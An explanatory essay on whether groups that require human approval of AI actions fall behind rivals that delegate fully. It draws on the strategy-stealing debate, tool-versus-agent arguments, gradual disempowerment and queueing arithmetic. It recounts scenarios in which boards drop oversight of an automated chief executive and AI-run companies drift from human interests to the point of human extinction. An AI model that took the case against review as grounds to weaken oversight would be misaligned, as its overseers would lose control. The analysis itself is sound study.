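# Human review time as a competitive disadvantage when rivals delegate to AI

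## What does it mean to fall behind because of human review?

In human review of AI, a person approves an AI system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. Organisations use it to catch mistakes and to keep control of software that spends their money or acts in their name. But review takes time, which a competitor can save by letting its AI act immediately. Whether that saving adds up to a lasting advantage is a question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want.

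Suppose two groups of equal size have the same money, the same computing power and their own copies of the same AI, and both want to grow. In the reviewing group, a person must approve every action the AI proposes, while the delegating group lets its AI act without waiting for anyone. At five on Monday afternoon, both AIs conclude that their group should buy a second factory, and each finds a suitable one for sale. The delegating group's AI signs the contract within minutes. The reviewing group's proposal sits in a queue until nine on Tuesday morning, when a manager reads it, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Both groups have made the same decision for the same reasons, but the reviewing group made it about sixteen hours later because of its review delay, which is the time between an AI's proposal and a person's decision on it, including time in the queue.

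The example leaves out the bad purchases that the manager would have stopped, although stopping them is the usual reason for having a manager. Without them, time is the only difference between the groups, so if the reviewing group ends up with less, it has fallen behind because of review.

In late 2026, AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with software tools, can often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams. With the right credentials, they can also update official records, send notices and pay out money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses a refund system of this kind as a running example.

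How much autonomy to give an AI agent is a separate choice from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this by describing how one imaginary agent, with the same model, tools and user request, would behave at five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans and the agent helps on demand. At the highest, the agent does everything and the user can only read its logs or switch it off. Two groups with the same AI can therefore move at different speeds because they give it different amounts of autonomy.

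### What alignment covers

Both AIs in the example are aligned with their owners in a narrow sense. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the more specific name "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition of alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how much it knows. An AI that buys apples because it believes its owner likes apples is aligned even if the owner prefers oranges. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction or miss a side effect, so the reviewing group has a reason to keep checking an AI whose intentions it trusts.

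An aligned AI also has to judge when to ask. In Christiano's account, it weighs how much the decision matters to the owner, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be. The delegating group's AI may therefore still ask a question now and then, but less often than the reviewing group's AI, which has to go back to a human every time.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The argument that careful users of AI need not lose ground starts from a different competition, between humans and unaligned AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that AI with goals of its own controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans can expect to keep about 99% in the long run only if they are as good as the AI at gaining influence with the same resources. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could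 use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

Flexible influence means money, power or other resources whose final use people can decide later. A factory that earns money qualifies, but a monument doesn't, because its use is already fixed. Flexibility matters because humans, as Christiano puts it, "don't yet know what we want in the long run", while an AI with one fixed goal can gather exactly what that goal requires.

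In game theory, "stealing" a strategy means using the one your opponent would have used. In some symmetric two-player games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then play that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win. This classic argument applies only to the player who moves first, so it doesn't help a player who knows the right move but makes it late.

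Christiano takes the arithmetic of the 99% from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In Taylor's game, players divide a fixed prize. Each submits one action, and their shares depend on everyone's actions and some unknown fact about the world. Shares are never negative and add up to 1, and if players swap actions, their shares swap too. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, provided it knows how the others choose their actions.

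In the proof, the large coalition divides into k − 1 groups, each as big as the minority, and any leftover players do as they like. Each group picks its actions by the minority's method. The rules are the same for every group, so each can expect the same share of the prize as the minority. There are k groups including the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/k of the prize. The case of 99% against 1% is k = 100, and the case of two equal groups is k = 2, where each can secure half by using its rival's method.

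The result has limits, some of which Taylor points out. A small coalition has no comparable guarantee, since in some symmetric games a majority can take nearly everything. This would matter if reviewing groups were the minority. The guarantee is also no better than proportional, and a reader of the post found games in which a coalition of almost two thirds cannot be sure of more than half. Real strategies also depend on each group's position, so a group that runs a railway would have to adapt a rival's plan for a harbour before using it.

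The most important limit here is that Taylor's game leaves out time. Every player submits one action, and none submits it late. If the real contest rewards early actions more than late ones, two groups with the same strategy but different delays are no longer interchangeable, and the proof does not apply to them. The slower group may still keep its half, but the symmetry argument no longer shows that it will.

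Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption in general. He finds it most plausible for ordinary resource gathering, where an aligned AI can do just what an unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". It seems less plausible in a parliament with obscure rules, where one faction may have manoeuvres that no other can match. He treats the assumption as a default and looks for ways it could fail. The commenter Wei Dai objected that it works better as a goal for people to achieve, and Christiano agreed that the goal could use its own name. Similarly, whether groups that use human review can match their rivals depends partly on how they arrange the review.

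### Lagging by choice

Since the 1960s, trade economists have used the term "imitation lag" for the time before producers in one country can make a new product that another country introduced. More broadly, it is the time by which one group trails another in using an equally good strategy. In trade, the followers trail because they have something to learn.

In Christiano's picture, an aligned AI has much less to learn from its rivals. When Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a plan too cryptic to observe, Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI finding an equally good plan itself, by an equally effective procedure, rather than watching and copying. In the running example, the reviewing group's AI already has the plan at five on Monday. The group trails by sixteen hours because it has decided that a person must look first. Better espionage or cleverer engineers, the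 usual remedies for an imitation lag, would not get the contract signed any sooner.

Keeping people in the loop can also make a group's decisions worse, not just slower. Wei Dai gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is taking the better squares, but that knowledge doesn't help you unless you hand all your moves to an AI of your own, because the moves you choose yourself will be worse. In the running example, by contrast, the manager approves exactly what the AI proposed, so the review delays the decision without changing its quality.

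### What Christiano's list leaves out

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure of alignment, in which people can build smart AI but cannot make it try to do what they want, so its strategies are no use to them. The commenter Lukas Finnveden grouped most of the eleven under three causes.

- Some goals are easier to gather influence for. It may be simpler to build an AI, or a company, around a target that is easy to check, and simpler to unite people around a plain goal than a complicated one.
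- The real contest doesn't have a fixed prize. One side can threaten to destroy things that the other side values, or leave others to pay for protecting everybody.
- Humans want more than influence. They want to stay alive, to talk to each other without falling prey to manipulation, and to live by various other preferences in the meantime.

The time that people take to review proposals is not among the eleven. Two of the entries come close to it.

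A reckless actor can pursue gains that a careful actor gives up, because it accepts some risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Christiano did not think this was a large problem, because it seemed to him much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. The delegating group is a little like the reckless actor because it skips a precaution. But it buys the same kind of factory as the reviewing group, while the reckless actor gains by doing things that others refuse to do. Any mistake the delegating group makes may also harm only itself.

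The other is scruples about how one acquires resources. People will not copy the quickest way to get rich if it involves something they find abhorrent. Wei Dai suggested an extreme case in which an unaligned AI might run computations that suffer, perhaps specifically so that decent competitors could not use its strategy. Christiano was unsure whether that could work. Like a scruple, a rule that a person must approve every action is a preference about means, but it delays every strategy instead of permanently ruling some out.

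Wei Dai also proposed an addition to the list under the heading "(Logical) Time is of the essence", but despite its title it does not cover delays caused by human review. He worried that a civilisation may need to make some momentous decisions early, as measured by how much computation it has done, and he said explicitly that he did not mean clock time. A proposal that waits overnight in a manager's queue uses up sixteen hours of clock time but almost no computation.

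### Three degrees of human involvement

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, distinguishes three relevant ways people can relate to an AI that acts for them.

When a person is *in the loop*, the machine prepares each action and waits for the person to approve it. The reviewing group works this way. When a person is *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself within limits the person set in advance. The person watches, can veto or halt it in real time, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. When people are *out of the loop*, they set the goal, the machine acts, and they hear about it later or not at all. The goal might be as broad as the one Christiano has in mind, which is to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits, rather than "Start a car company".

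Only in-the-loop approval makes every action wait. A manager on the loop might monitor purchases as they happen, having authorized the AI to sign any contract below a certain sum. The factory still changes hands on Monday. In terms of speed, this manager belongs with those who delegate, despite keeping a good deal of control. That control depends on what the limits allow, because a veto is of little use once an irreversible purchase has gone through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore restricts this kind of freedom to actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences.

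Most real organisations will fall between the two groups. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend choosing the level of autonomy separately for each class of task, with a person approving some actions and not others. In one of the five levels that Feng and colleagues describe, the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval, and the agent does the rest unprompted. A group that works this way spends review time only on the actions it holds back. The pure reviewing group loses the most time because it holds back every action.

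### Checking a proposal and deciding what to want

Review is easy to confuse with deliberation, which is people's thinking about what they want and which risks they are willing to take. A manager reviewing a proposal asks whether a particular factory, at a particular price, serves the group's aims. Deliberation is about the aims themselves, such as whether the group wants to be rich at all or what it would do with the money.

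People can deliberate about their goals for years without delaying a single purchase, provided that the resources their AI gathers in the meantime are flexible. This is the basis of a proposal to let AIs compete now while people decide later what they want. Review, however, delays each action until a person approves it. A group could therefore fall behind because its contracts wait until morning for someone to read them, even if its slow deliberation about goals does not hold it back.

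Working out what a decision would do sometimes raises the question of what the group wants. A manager reviewing a factory contract may notice that the factory would pollute a river and realise that the group has never decided how much it minds. The group also has to decide that before the contract can go ahead.

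## Why would groups that review AI proposals lose to groups that do not?

In the running example, the reviewing group bought its factory sixteen hours after its rival. A group could be sixteen hours late on every purchase without losing long-run influence, so an argument that the delay causes such a loss needs four premises.

1. Review adds time that the group cannot hide. If the seller's lawyers need a week to prepare the sale anyway, the manager can read the proposal in the meantime and delay nothing. The premise fails wherever people can check a proposal while some other unavoidable step is going on.
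2. Review improves results too little to compensate. A manager who stops one ruinous purchase in fifty may earn back the hours spent on the other forty-nine, and then the premise fails.
3. Speed turns into lasting influence. It does if early profits pay for further growth, or if there is only one good factory for sale. It doesn't if the reviewing group can buy an equally good one on Tuesday and both groups soon run out of worthwhile things to buy.
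4. Nobody restrains the fast groups. A law that makes everyone review, an insurer that refuses to cover unreviewed contracts, or an agreement between the rivals could each remove the advantage.

All four conditions have to hold at once, though each can hold to a different degree. The argument also assumes that the delegating group's AI keeps doing what the group wants. If it doesn't, skipping review may increase the AI's influence rather than its owners'.

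### Should AI only advise?

Much of this reasoning comes from an older debate about whether AI should take actions at all. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed, on behalf of the charity evaluator GiveWell, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best achieve an aim, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool shows a person the result, along with the action's likely effects and some alternatives.

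Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He thought that nearly all software keeps calculating separate from acting, so programmers can choose to leave the acting out. He expected very capable AI to come in this form by default. The post *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everyone and to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can read both plans before either is carried out.

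In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how the separation between answering a question and acting on the answer breaks down at work. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this safely had taken long experience and many errors. The administrator did it because there was other work to do, not because of pressure from a competitor, so a group may drop review even when it has no rivals.

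Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favors AIs that act without human approval. People want results, and advice is only a substitute. A driver, for example, wants directions only in order to arrive. Having a person approve each action also limits the speed of the whole process, so as the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing that person. Gwern thinks an owner might even switch to an AI that is worse in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper. An AI acting alone can therefore make more mistakes than an AI with a human checker and still win, if the extra mistakes do less harm than the delay.

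Gwern also expects human reviewers to become less useful, because people who follow advice all day lose the skill to question it, and a summary can leave out the one drawback its reader would have cared about. Gwern's main examples are automated trading and computer-assisted chess. Gwern thinks law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together might slow or stop the change, but the pressure to delegate would remain.

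This explains well why an owner would be tempted to stop reviewing, but it gives much less reason to think that an owner who resists the temptation falls further behind each year. It also describes a slower arrangement than the reviewing group's. With Karnofsky's tool, a person must both approve the action and carry it out, whereas the reviewing group's AI signs the contract itself once the manager agrees. Some of the inconvenience Gwern describes, such as still having to drive the car, disappears once the AI may act after approval.

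The essay also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. An AI that can act can also choose only to give advice, so it should never do worse than a pure adviser, at least once it has learnt when acting does harm. In the running example the two groups have the same AI, so this matters only if the reviewing group insists on approving the AI's research too. A group that approves purchases but lets the AI read and experiment freely gives up little of this advantage, though its AI has to wait longer to see how each purchase turns out.

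One reply to Gwern was that advising and acting systems will specialise more than they compete. On this view, the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. For example, about 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, went into the predictor, and a light addition made it a usable chatbot. An acting system could likewise be a thin layer on top of a large predictor. The person who made this reply did not think that humans must always stay in the loop, and the reply does not imply that they should. Two groups could rent the same predictor and still disagree about whether the layer on top must wait for a manager's approval.

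In 2023, one commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was winning because developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. Others at the time thought both predictions were wrong, since the models were far more general than Karnofsky's examples and hardly acted on their own. Agents can now finish a day's programming unaided, which settles the dispute in Gwern's favour. Whether people should approve what agents do is still an open question, because an agent can ask for approval before it acts.

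### How a delay could become permanent

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which slower companies never catch up. Software firms begin to sell "management assistants" that recommend profitable decisions and soon manage staff directly. Companies that automate few of their decisions fall behind, so the rest automate too. The most automated companies reply faster and can handle more deals at once. They trade more and more with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-run manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They adopt digital currencies to avoid waiting for banks run by people. Eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need, and humanity dies out.

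Critch tells the story several times with the roles changed. In one version, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose significance. Critch calls what these versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same end whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who get there no matter who walks in front.

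This story adds a mechanism that the example of the two factories lacks, though a story is not evidence that any of this will happen. Speed is a greater advantage when the people you deal with are fast too. Suppose the seller of the second factory also uses an AI that acts at once. On Monday evening it has two interested buyers, and only one can sign then. The reviewing group loses the whole factory instead of sixteen hours of its output. The version with the banks is relevant to whether the companies would be restrained, because the governments that might slow them down are competing with each other.

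In the comments, Christiano asked why the companies in the story stop serving their shareholders. By the strategy-stealing argument, a company with an aligned AI can automate just as fully and still give its owners the proceeds, so he asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against their interests.

Critch describes a scenario in which something very close to review delay puts companies at a disadvantage. At first, a company's automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, whose feedback keeps the AI close to what the board wants. The board then notices that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to carry on without them, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. The companies drift away from what people want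 because the boards have given up oversight to keep pace with their rivals.

Christiano replied that this chief executive was misaligned from the start. If an AI takes your property and won't return it unless you check on it every day, the problem is the AI's misalignment rather than the daily checks. An AI that tried to do what the board wanted wouldn't need those checks, so the board would lose little by dropping the meetings. Another reader suspected that the two had different kinds of meetings in mind. If a small team can keep the AI in line with a couple of days' work, the AI is only slightly misaligned, though even that might be too slow for the market. Christiano's description fits better if the checks take effort comparable to training the AI.

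They also disagreed about how much a small handicap matters. Christiano compared it to saving a little less than everyone else. He estimated that if the average group reinvests 99% of its income and yours reinvests 95%, your share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is nearer a third.) That is a slow loss relative to the economy's growth. But the comparison helps reviewing groups only if their delays also handicap them by just a few per cent, and the example of the seller who wants a signature tonight suggests that some delays are much worse.

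On restraint, another commenter pointed out that the United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry. The commenter added that these governments regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident and saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures keep giving up control of their technology until people die out.

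### Competition without power-seeking AI

In Critch's story it is hard to tell whether the machines have turned against people or people have handed everything over to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the difference need not matter. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have so far needed people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, while one funded by oil can ignore them. If AI does the work, most governments could be able to ignore their citizens too. This can happen without any AI seeking power, just by companies, officials and individuals each responding to their own incentives.

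Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies which keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage against those that cede control to AI, perhaps so great that they cannot compete. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning face similar pressure from other states. Delay is only part of the reason, because they also expect AI to make better decisions about investment and supply chains. A company that overruled its AI would therefore lose by making worse decisions, even if it made them instantly. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how large the disadvantage is or how much of it comes from waiting.

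Their case for why restraint may fail is stronger. They propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a company loses by following a rule, the more it gains by getting around it. And if only some countries adopt the rule, the countries where people have the least say may end up with the most powerful economies.

A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that power is more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI that is misaligned in the ordinary way, than to be gradually lost by everyone. The objection assumes that AI developers can prevent gross lying if they want to, that societies don't grant AI strong property rights before they have good reason to trust it, and that there is no all-out global war. Under those conditions, the owners of capital will still be human, will know what their AIs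 are doing and can give them different work. One of the paper's authors granted that it should perhaps have described human power grabs, but added that in a slow transition it is hard to tell a power grab from growing fast enough not to be outcompeted.

Even if the objection is right, a group that reviews AI proposals still loses to the people who own the fastest AI. That would be better for humanity than losing control to machines, but the people who insisted on approving every contract would have less influence than they started with.

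One participant in the discussion thought that asking an AI for advice was far too slow to protect people from losing power. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, the participant argued, an organisation that spends hours or weeks on a real one would be destroying itself. The participant imagined two teams, A and B, both initially run by people. A's people ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. B's people ask for the same thing, but only if they are certain to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The participant predicted that A would survive, but its people would no longer be in charge.

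The reply questioned the game's rule that only one team can survive. If both can, what matters is how much power B loses in the week and whether it loses more in the next. It also held that, if alignment is solved, B's AI can steal A's strategy, so B need lose almost nothing.

The two sides mean different things by "staying in charge." B's people would have to spend time on review all week, but deciding what to do with the winnings could wait until Sunday.

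### Labour, values and the things valued

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from what is valued. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard supplies the labour, your love for your children directs it, and the children are what you value. Today one person often fills all three roles, by working for their own benefit according to their own wishes. Carlsmith expects almost all human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do everything people can. Human values might still compete if AI did the work and people decided what it was for.

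A group that reviews AI proposals is slower because it has a human do the work of reading contracts. If it wants review only to ensure good purchases, it could have a second aligned AI check the contracts without giving up any of its aims. But some groups may want people to make their decisions even when an AI would make the same ones. These groups value approving contracts themselves, so they could match their rivals' speed only by giving up part of what they were competing for.

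Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways competition can go wrong. In one, everybody ends up worse off than they could have been. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, and they could solve the problem by agreeing to reduce them, though that may be hard. In the other, competition favours some values over others, which makes the strategy-stealing assumption false. His extreme case is a civilisation of "locusts" that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paperclips, would not copy that strategy. They also could not negotiate an end to the burning, because consuming resources is all the locusts want.

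Review delay can be either kind, depending on why the rival doesn't review. Critch's boards would all like to hold their meetings and skip them only because the others do. If they all agreed to wait until morning, none would fall behind and each would get its checks back. A rival that sees no point in checks would give up speed under such an agreement and get nothing it wants in return, so competition favours it for caring less about review. It is still easier to deal with than the locusts, because it has nothing against review and might accept payment for the lost time.

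Some rivals skip review even though their own standards call for it. Carlsmith lists this among the possible failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, since less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. He describes this as a problem of rationality more than of values. His example is an agent that never stops to think about the great suffering its strategy causes, though it would be troubled if it did. Such a rival gains from its speed even if review would have improved its results, as long as its mistakes harm it too late to affect the competition.

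During questions, Carlsmith admitted that his locusts example was slightly unfair, because he could choose, from all possible values, the ones that would beat good values. Real competition may never produce such values. This is less reassuring for groups that review AI proposals, because a rival with ordinary values can outcompete them if its manager stops reading the contracts.

Carlsmith's general remedy is to constrain competition, either by preventing the more competitive values from arising or by keeping those who hold them from growing too strong. He thinks this may be necessary but finds it frightening, because whoever has the power to do it could also use that power to impose tyranny or stagnation. The argument that reviewing groups would lose assumes that nobody restrains the fast groups. Carlsmith's remedy would change that, but some reviewing groups might consider its risks worse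 than falling behind.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk extended the point about caution to a race to launch space probes, where people who wanted to reflect first would be at a disadvantage against those who launched at once. Speed could turn into lasting influence here because a star system has no owner until someone arrives, and whoever arrives first may be able to keep it. The commenter thought it about 80% likely that defence in space is easier than attack. That would protect whatever the slower group already held, but it would also make the faster group's early claims permanent.

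## How much influence does a given delay cost?

The cost of a delay depends on how much the rival grows while the reviewing group waits, and on whether the wait happens once or in every round of growth. A single wait is the easiest case to work out. Suppose both groups' resources double in the same time, D, and the reviewing group starts later than its rival by a time L. In the running example, the first factory opens sixteen hours late, but the manager approves every later purchase while the group is still saving up for it, so nothing else has to wait. From then on, the reviewing group always has what its rival had a time L earlier. Resources grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time, so the reviewing group's size as a fraction of its rival's is

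2^(−L/D)

At 3% annual growth, roughly the present rate for the world economy, resources double about every 23 years, and a week's delay leaves the reviewing group with 0.06% fewer resources than its rival. If resources double every year, the same delay leaves it with 1.3% fewer. If they double every month, it has 15% fewer, which gives it 46% of the two groups' combined resources instead of half. A sixteen-hour delay makes about a tenth as much difference in each case.

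These percentages stay the same however long the growth continues. After ten more doublings, the gap in money and each group's wealth are both about a thousand times larger. Influence usually depends on the percentage, because the groups are bidding against each other for the same things.

Longer delays matter much more. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This is the same formula with L = 2 and D = 1. Waiting for a manager's approval is unlikely to delay a purchase by two years, but a public inquiry might.

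The loss from a given delay stays fixed only if growth is steady. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, because output can pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. In its simplest model, an economy's size is proportional to 1/x, where x is the time left until a date on which the model gives infinite output. No real economy could reach that date, but the model shows how accelerating growth increases the loss from a delay. A group that stays one week behind has a size proportional to 1/(x + 1 week), so it is about 2% smaller than its rival a year before the date and half its rival's size a week before.

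Forethought gives two reasons why this might not happen between countries. If two countries trade heavily, each one's growth depends on their combined economy, so the smaller one also grows faster. Latecomers can also copy inventions that the leader had to develop. Both effects would help a reviewing group that trades with its faster rivals, although the manager would still have to review each copied invention.

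### A delay in every cycle

Now suppose the profits from the first factory sit in the bank while the manager reads the next proposal. The second factory is late by two review delays, the third by three, and so on. This is serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Research is often serial too, since the result of one experiment may determine what to try next.

Let the AI's part of each cycle take a time T and the review a time H. The delegating group finishes a cycle every T, and the reviewing group finishes one every T + H. If each cycle multiplies a group's resources by the same factor, the reviewing group's growth rate is

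T/(T + H)

of its rival's. With nine hours of AI work and one hour of review, that is 90%. By the time the rival has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times its original size, the reviewing group has doubled nine times and is 512 times its original size. It is now half as big as its rival. Ten rival doublings later it is a quarter as big, and there is no point at which the decline stops. In general, its relative size halves every (T + H)/H rival doublings.

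Christiano's comparison with a group that reinvests 95% of its income while others reinvest 99% fits this formula. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, that group grows about 4% more slowly than the others. Adding 24 minutes of review to a ten-hour cycle would have the same effect, and adding an hour would slow growth two and a half times as much.

The sixteen-hour wait looks almost harmless by this standard if it comes only once per doubling. If the economy doubles yearly, the reviewing group would take about 550 years to fall to half its rival's size. If it doubles monthly, the group would take just under four years. Growth that is twelve times faster makes the decline about 140 times faster, because each wait takes up a larger share of the doubling time and the waits come more often. If each doubling required thirty such approvals in a row, the group would fall to half its rival's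 size in about 19 years with yearly doubling and in about two and a half months with monthly doubling.

### Why the same hour costs more as AI gets faster

Faster AI shortens T and leaves H alone. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, for computers with many processors. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, of which a fraction f can be sped up and the rest cannot. If that fraction goes s times faster, it takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore goes faster by a factor of

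1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows, f/s approaches zero, so the factor approaches 1/(1 − f) but never exceeds it. With nine hours of AI work and one of review, f is 0.9, so even an infinitely fast AI would make the reviewing group's cycles only ten times faster. Review places no such limit on the delegating group. The table shows what happens when the AI becomes 10 times faster, then 100 times faster.

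| AI work per cycle | Review per cycle | Reviewing group's growth rate as a share of its rival's | Rival doublings until its relative size halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 10 |
| 54 minutes | 1 hour | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 8% | 1.1 |

The reviewing group also gains from the better AI. From the first row to the last, its cycles become about nine times as fast, while its rival's become a hundred times as fast.

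Gwern applies Amdahl's law to a person overseeing a trading algorithm. If the person accounts for half the time each decision takes, the whole process can never become more than twice as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from hardware design in which producing a candidate design takes a fifth of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235, and the limit is 1.25. The paper warns against reading this as a limit on AI in general, because AI may also speed up the specification, debugging and checking that make up the other four fifths. A group that requires human review, however, has reserved that step for a person, so AI cannot take it over.

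*Between Spark and Silicon* also points out that speeding up a stage saves no time if its output was already waiting for a compulsory review. A manager who looks at proposals only at nine each morning will approve a factory at the same time whether the AI proposed it at noon or at five the day before. Better AI won't make such a group faster until the group changes its timetable.

The delegating group can't shorten T indefinitely by adding copies of its AI. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that timed teams of different sizes on tasks divided among their AI agents in advance. Tasks made of independent parts gained the most from extra agents, though they still fell well short of Amdahl's limit. Tasks whose steps depended on each other gained almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar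 point about research, where adding researchers helps only as far as the work can be split up and usefully recombined. So in serial work, faster AIs widen the gap between the two groups much more than additional AIs do.

A group can also use extra agents to take on more jobs in the same time, rather than to finish the same job sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human thinking as the part of a job that more agents can't speed up, mentions this idea, Gustafson's law, as the counterpoint to Amdahl's law.

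### Many proposals at once

Suppose the AI is running fifty projects, none of which needs results from the others. While one waits for approval, the AI works on the rest. Each project finishes late by the review delay, but the group finishes as many projects a month as its rival does. This is parallel work, in which steps can run at the same time, and the loss is the fixed one from the first formula, with L equal to the review delay. It stays fixed as long as the reviewers keep up and no money sits unused while projects await review.

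If proposals arrive, on average, faster than reviewers can read them, the wait for review grows without limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors are very costly, gives the example of an institution that limits its examiners to 100 hours of review a week. Suppose its submissions need 110 hours a week. The backlog then grows by ten hours every week, reaching 520 hours after a year. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which the reviewers clear it, so a new submission would wait more than five weeks. After another year, it would wait more than ten. A temporary surge does no lasting harm, because the examiners can work it off later.

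Waits become long well before that point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI output arriving at random times. The average wait before anyone starts on a proposal is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, s is the average time the team spends on a proposal, and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by s). If every proposal takes exactly one hour, c is zero, and a team that is busy half the time keeps proposals waiting for half an hour on average. At 90% the average wait is four and a half hours, and at 99% it is more than two days of round-the-clock work. A group that staffs its review team so that nobody sits idle will therefore have long delays.

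Waits grow longer when the time per proposal varies. Bartolucci and Vivo include the time spent later repairing errors the reviewer missed, since the same people often have to do both jobs. Suppose each check takes half an hour, but one proposal in twenty goes wrong afterwards and needs ten hours of repairs. The average is still one hour per proposal, but at 90% of capacity the average wait is now about 26 hours instead of four and a half, because an occasional bad case holds up everything behind it. An hour of human attention per proposal can therefore mean a delay of half an hour or of more than a day, and measuring how long people spend reading would miss most of the difference.

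Growth pushes every such team towards its limit. If the number of proposals doubles whenever the group's resources double, and the number of reviewers stays the same, a team that is busy 10% of the time reaches capacity after 3.3 doublings. From then on it approves the same number of proposals every week, so the group grows by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. If the two groups are the same size at that point, then by the time the rival has doubled ten times, it is 1,024 times larger and the reviewing group is about eight times larger. This loss is far greater than the 50% in the nine-hour example, although the review work seemed at first to cause only a small fixed loss.

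The group can put this off by moving people into review from jobs that AI has taken over. Binder calculates that if one task in twenty resists automation, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because the people who did the other nineteen can move to that one. He expects that AI will probably be able to do the remaining tasks by then. But a group that keeps a task for people on principle would still not hand it over, so it would need more workers after 20-fold growth, which is only 4.3 doublings.

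A better way around limited review capacity may be to make each proposal bigger. A contract for ten factories need not take ten times as long to read as a contract for one. Review capacity limits the number of decisions, so it limits growth only in businesses that need more decisions to grow. An investment fund can grow tenfold by placing larger orders, but a courier firm that grows tenfold has ten times as many parcels to route.

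### When a small fast group catches up

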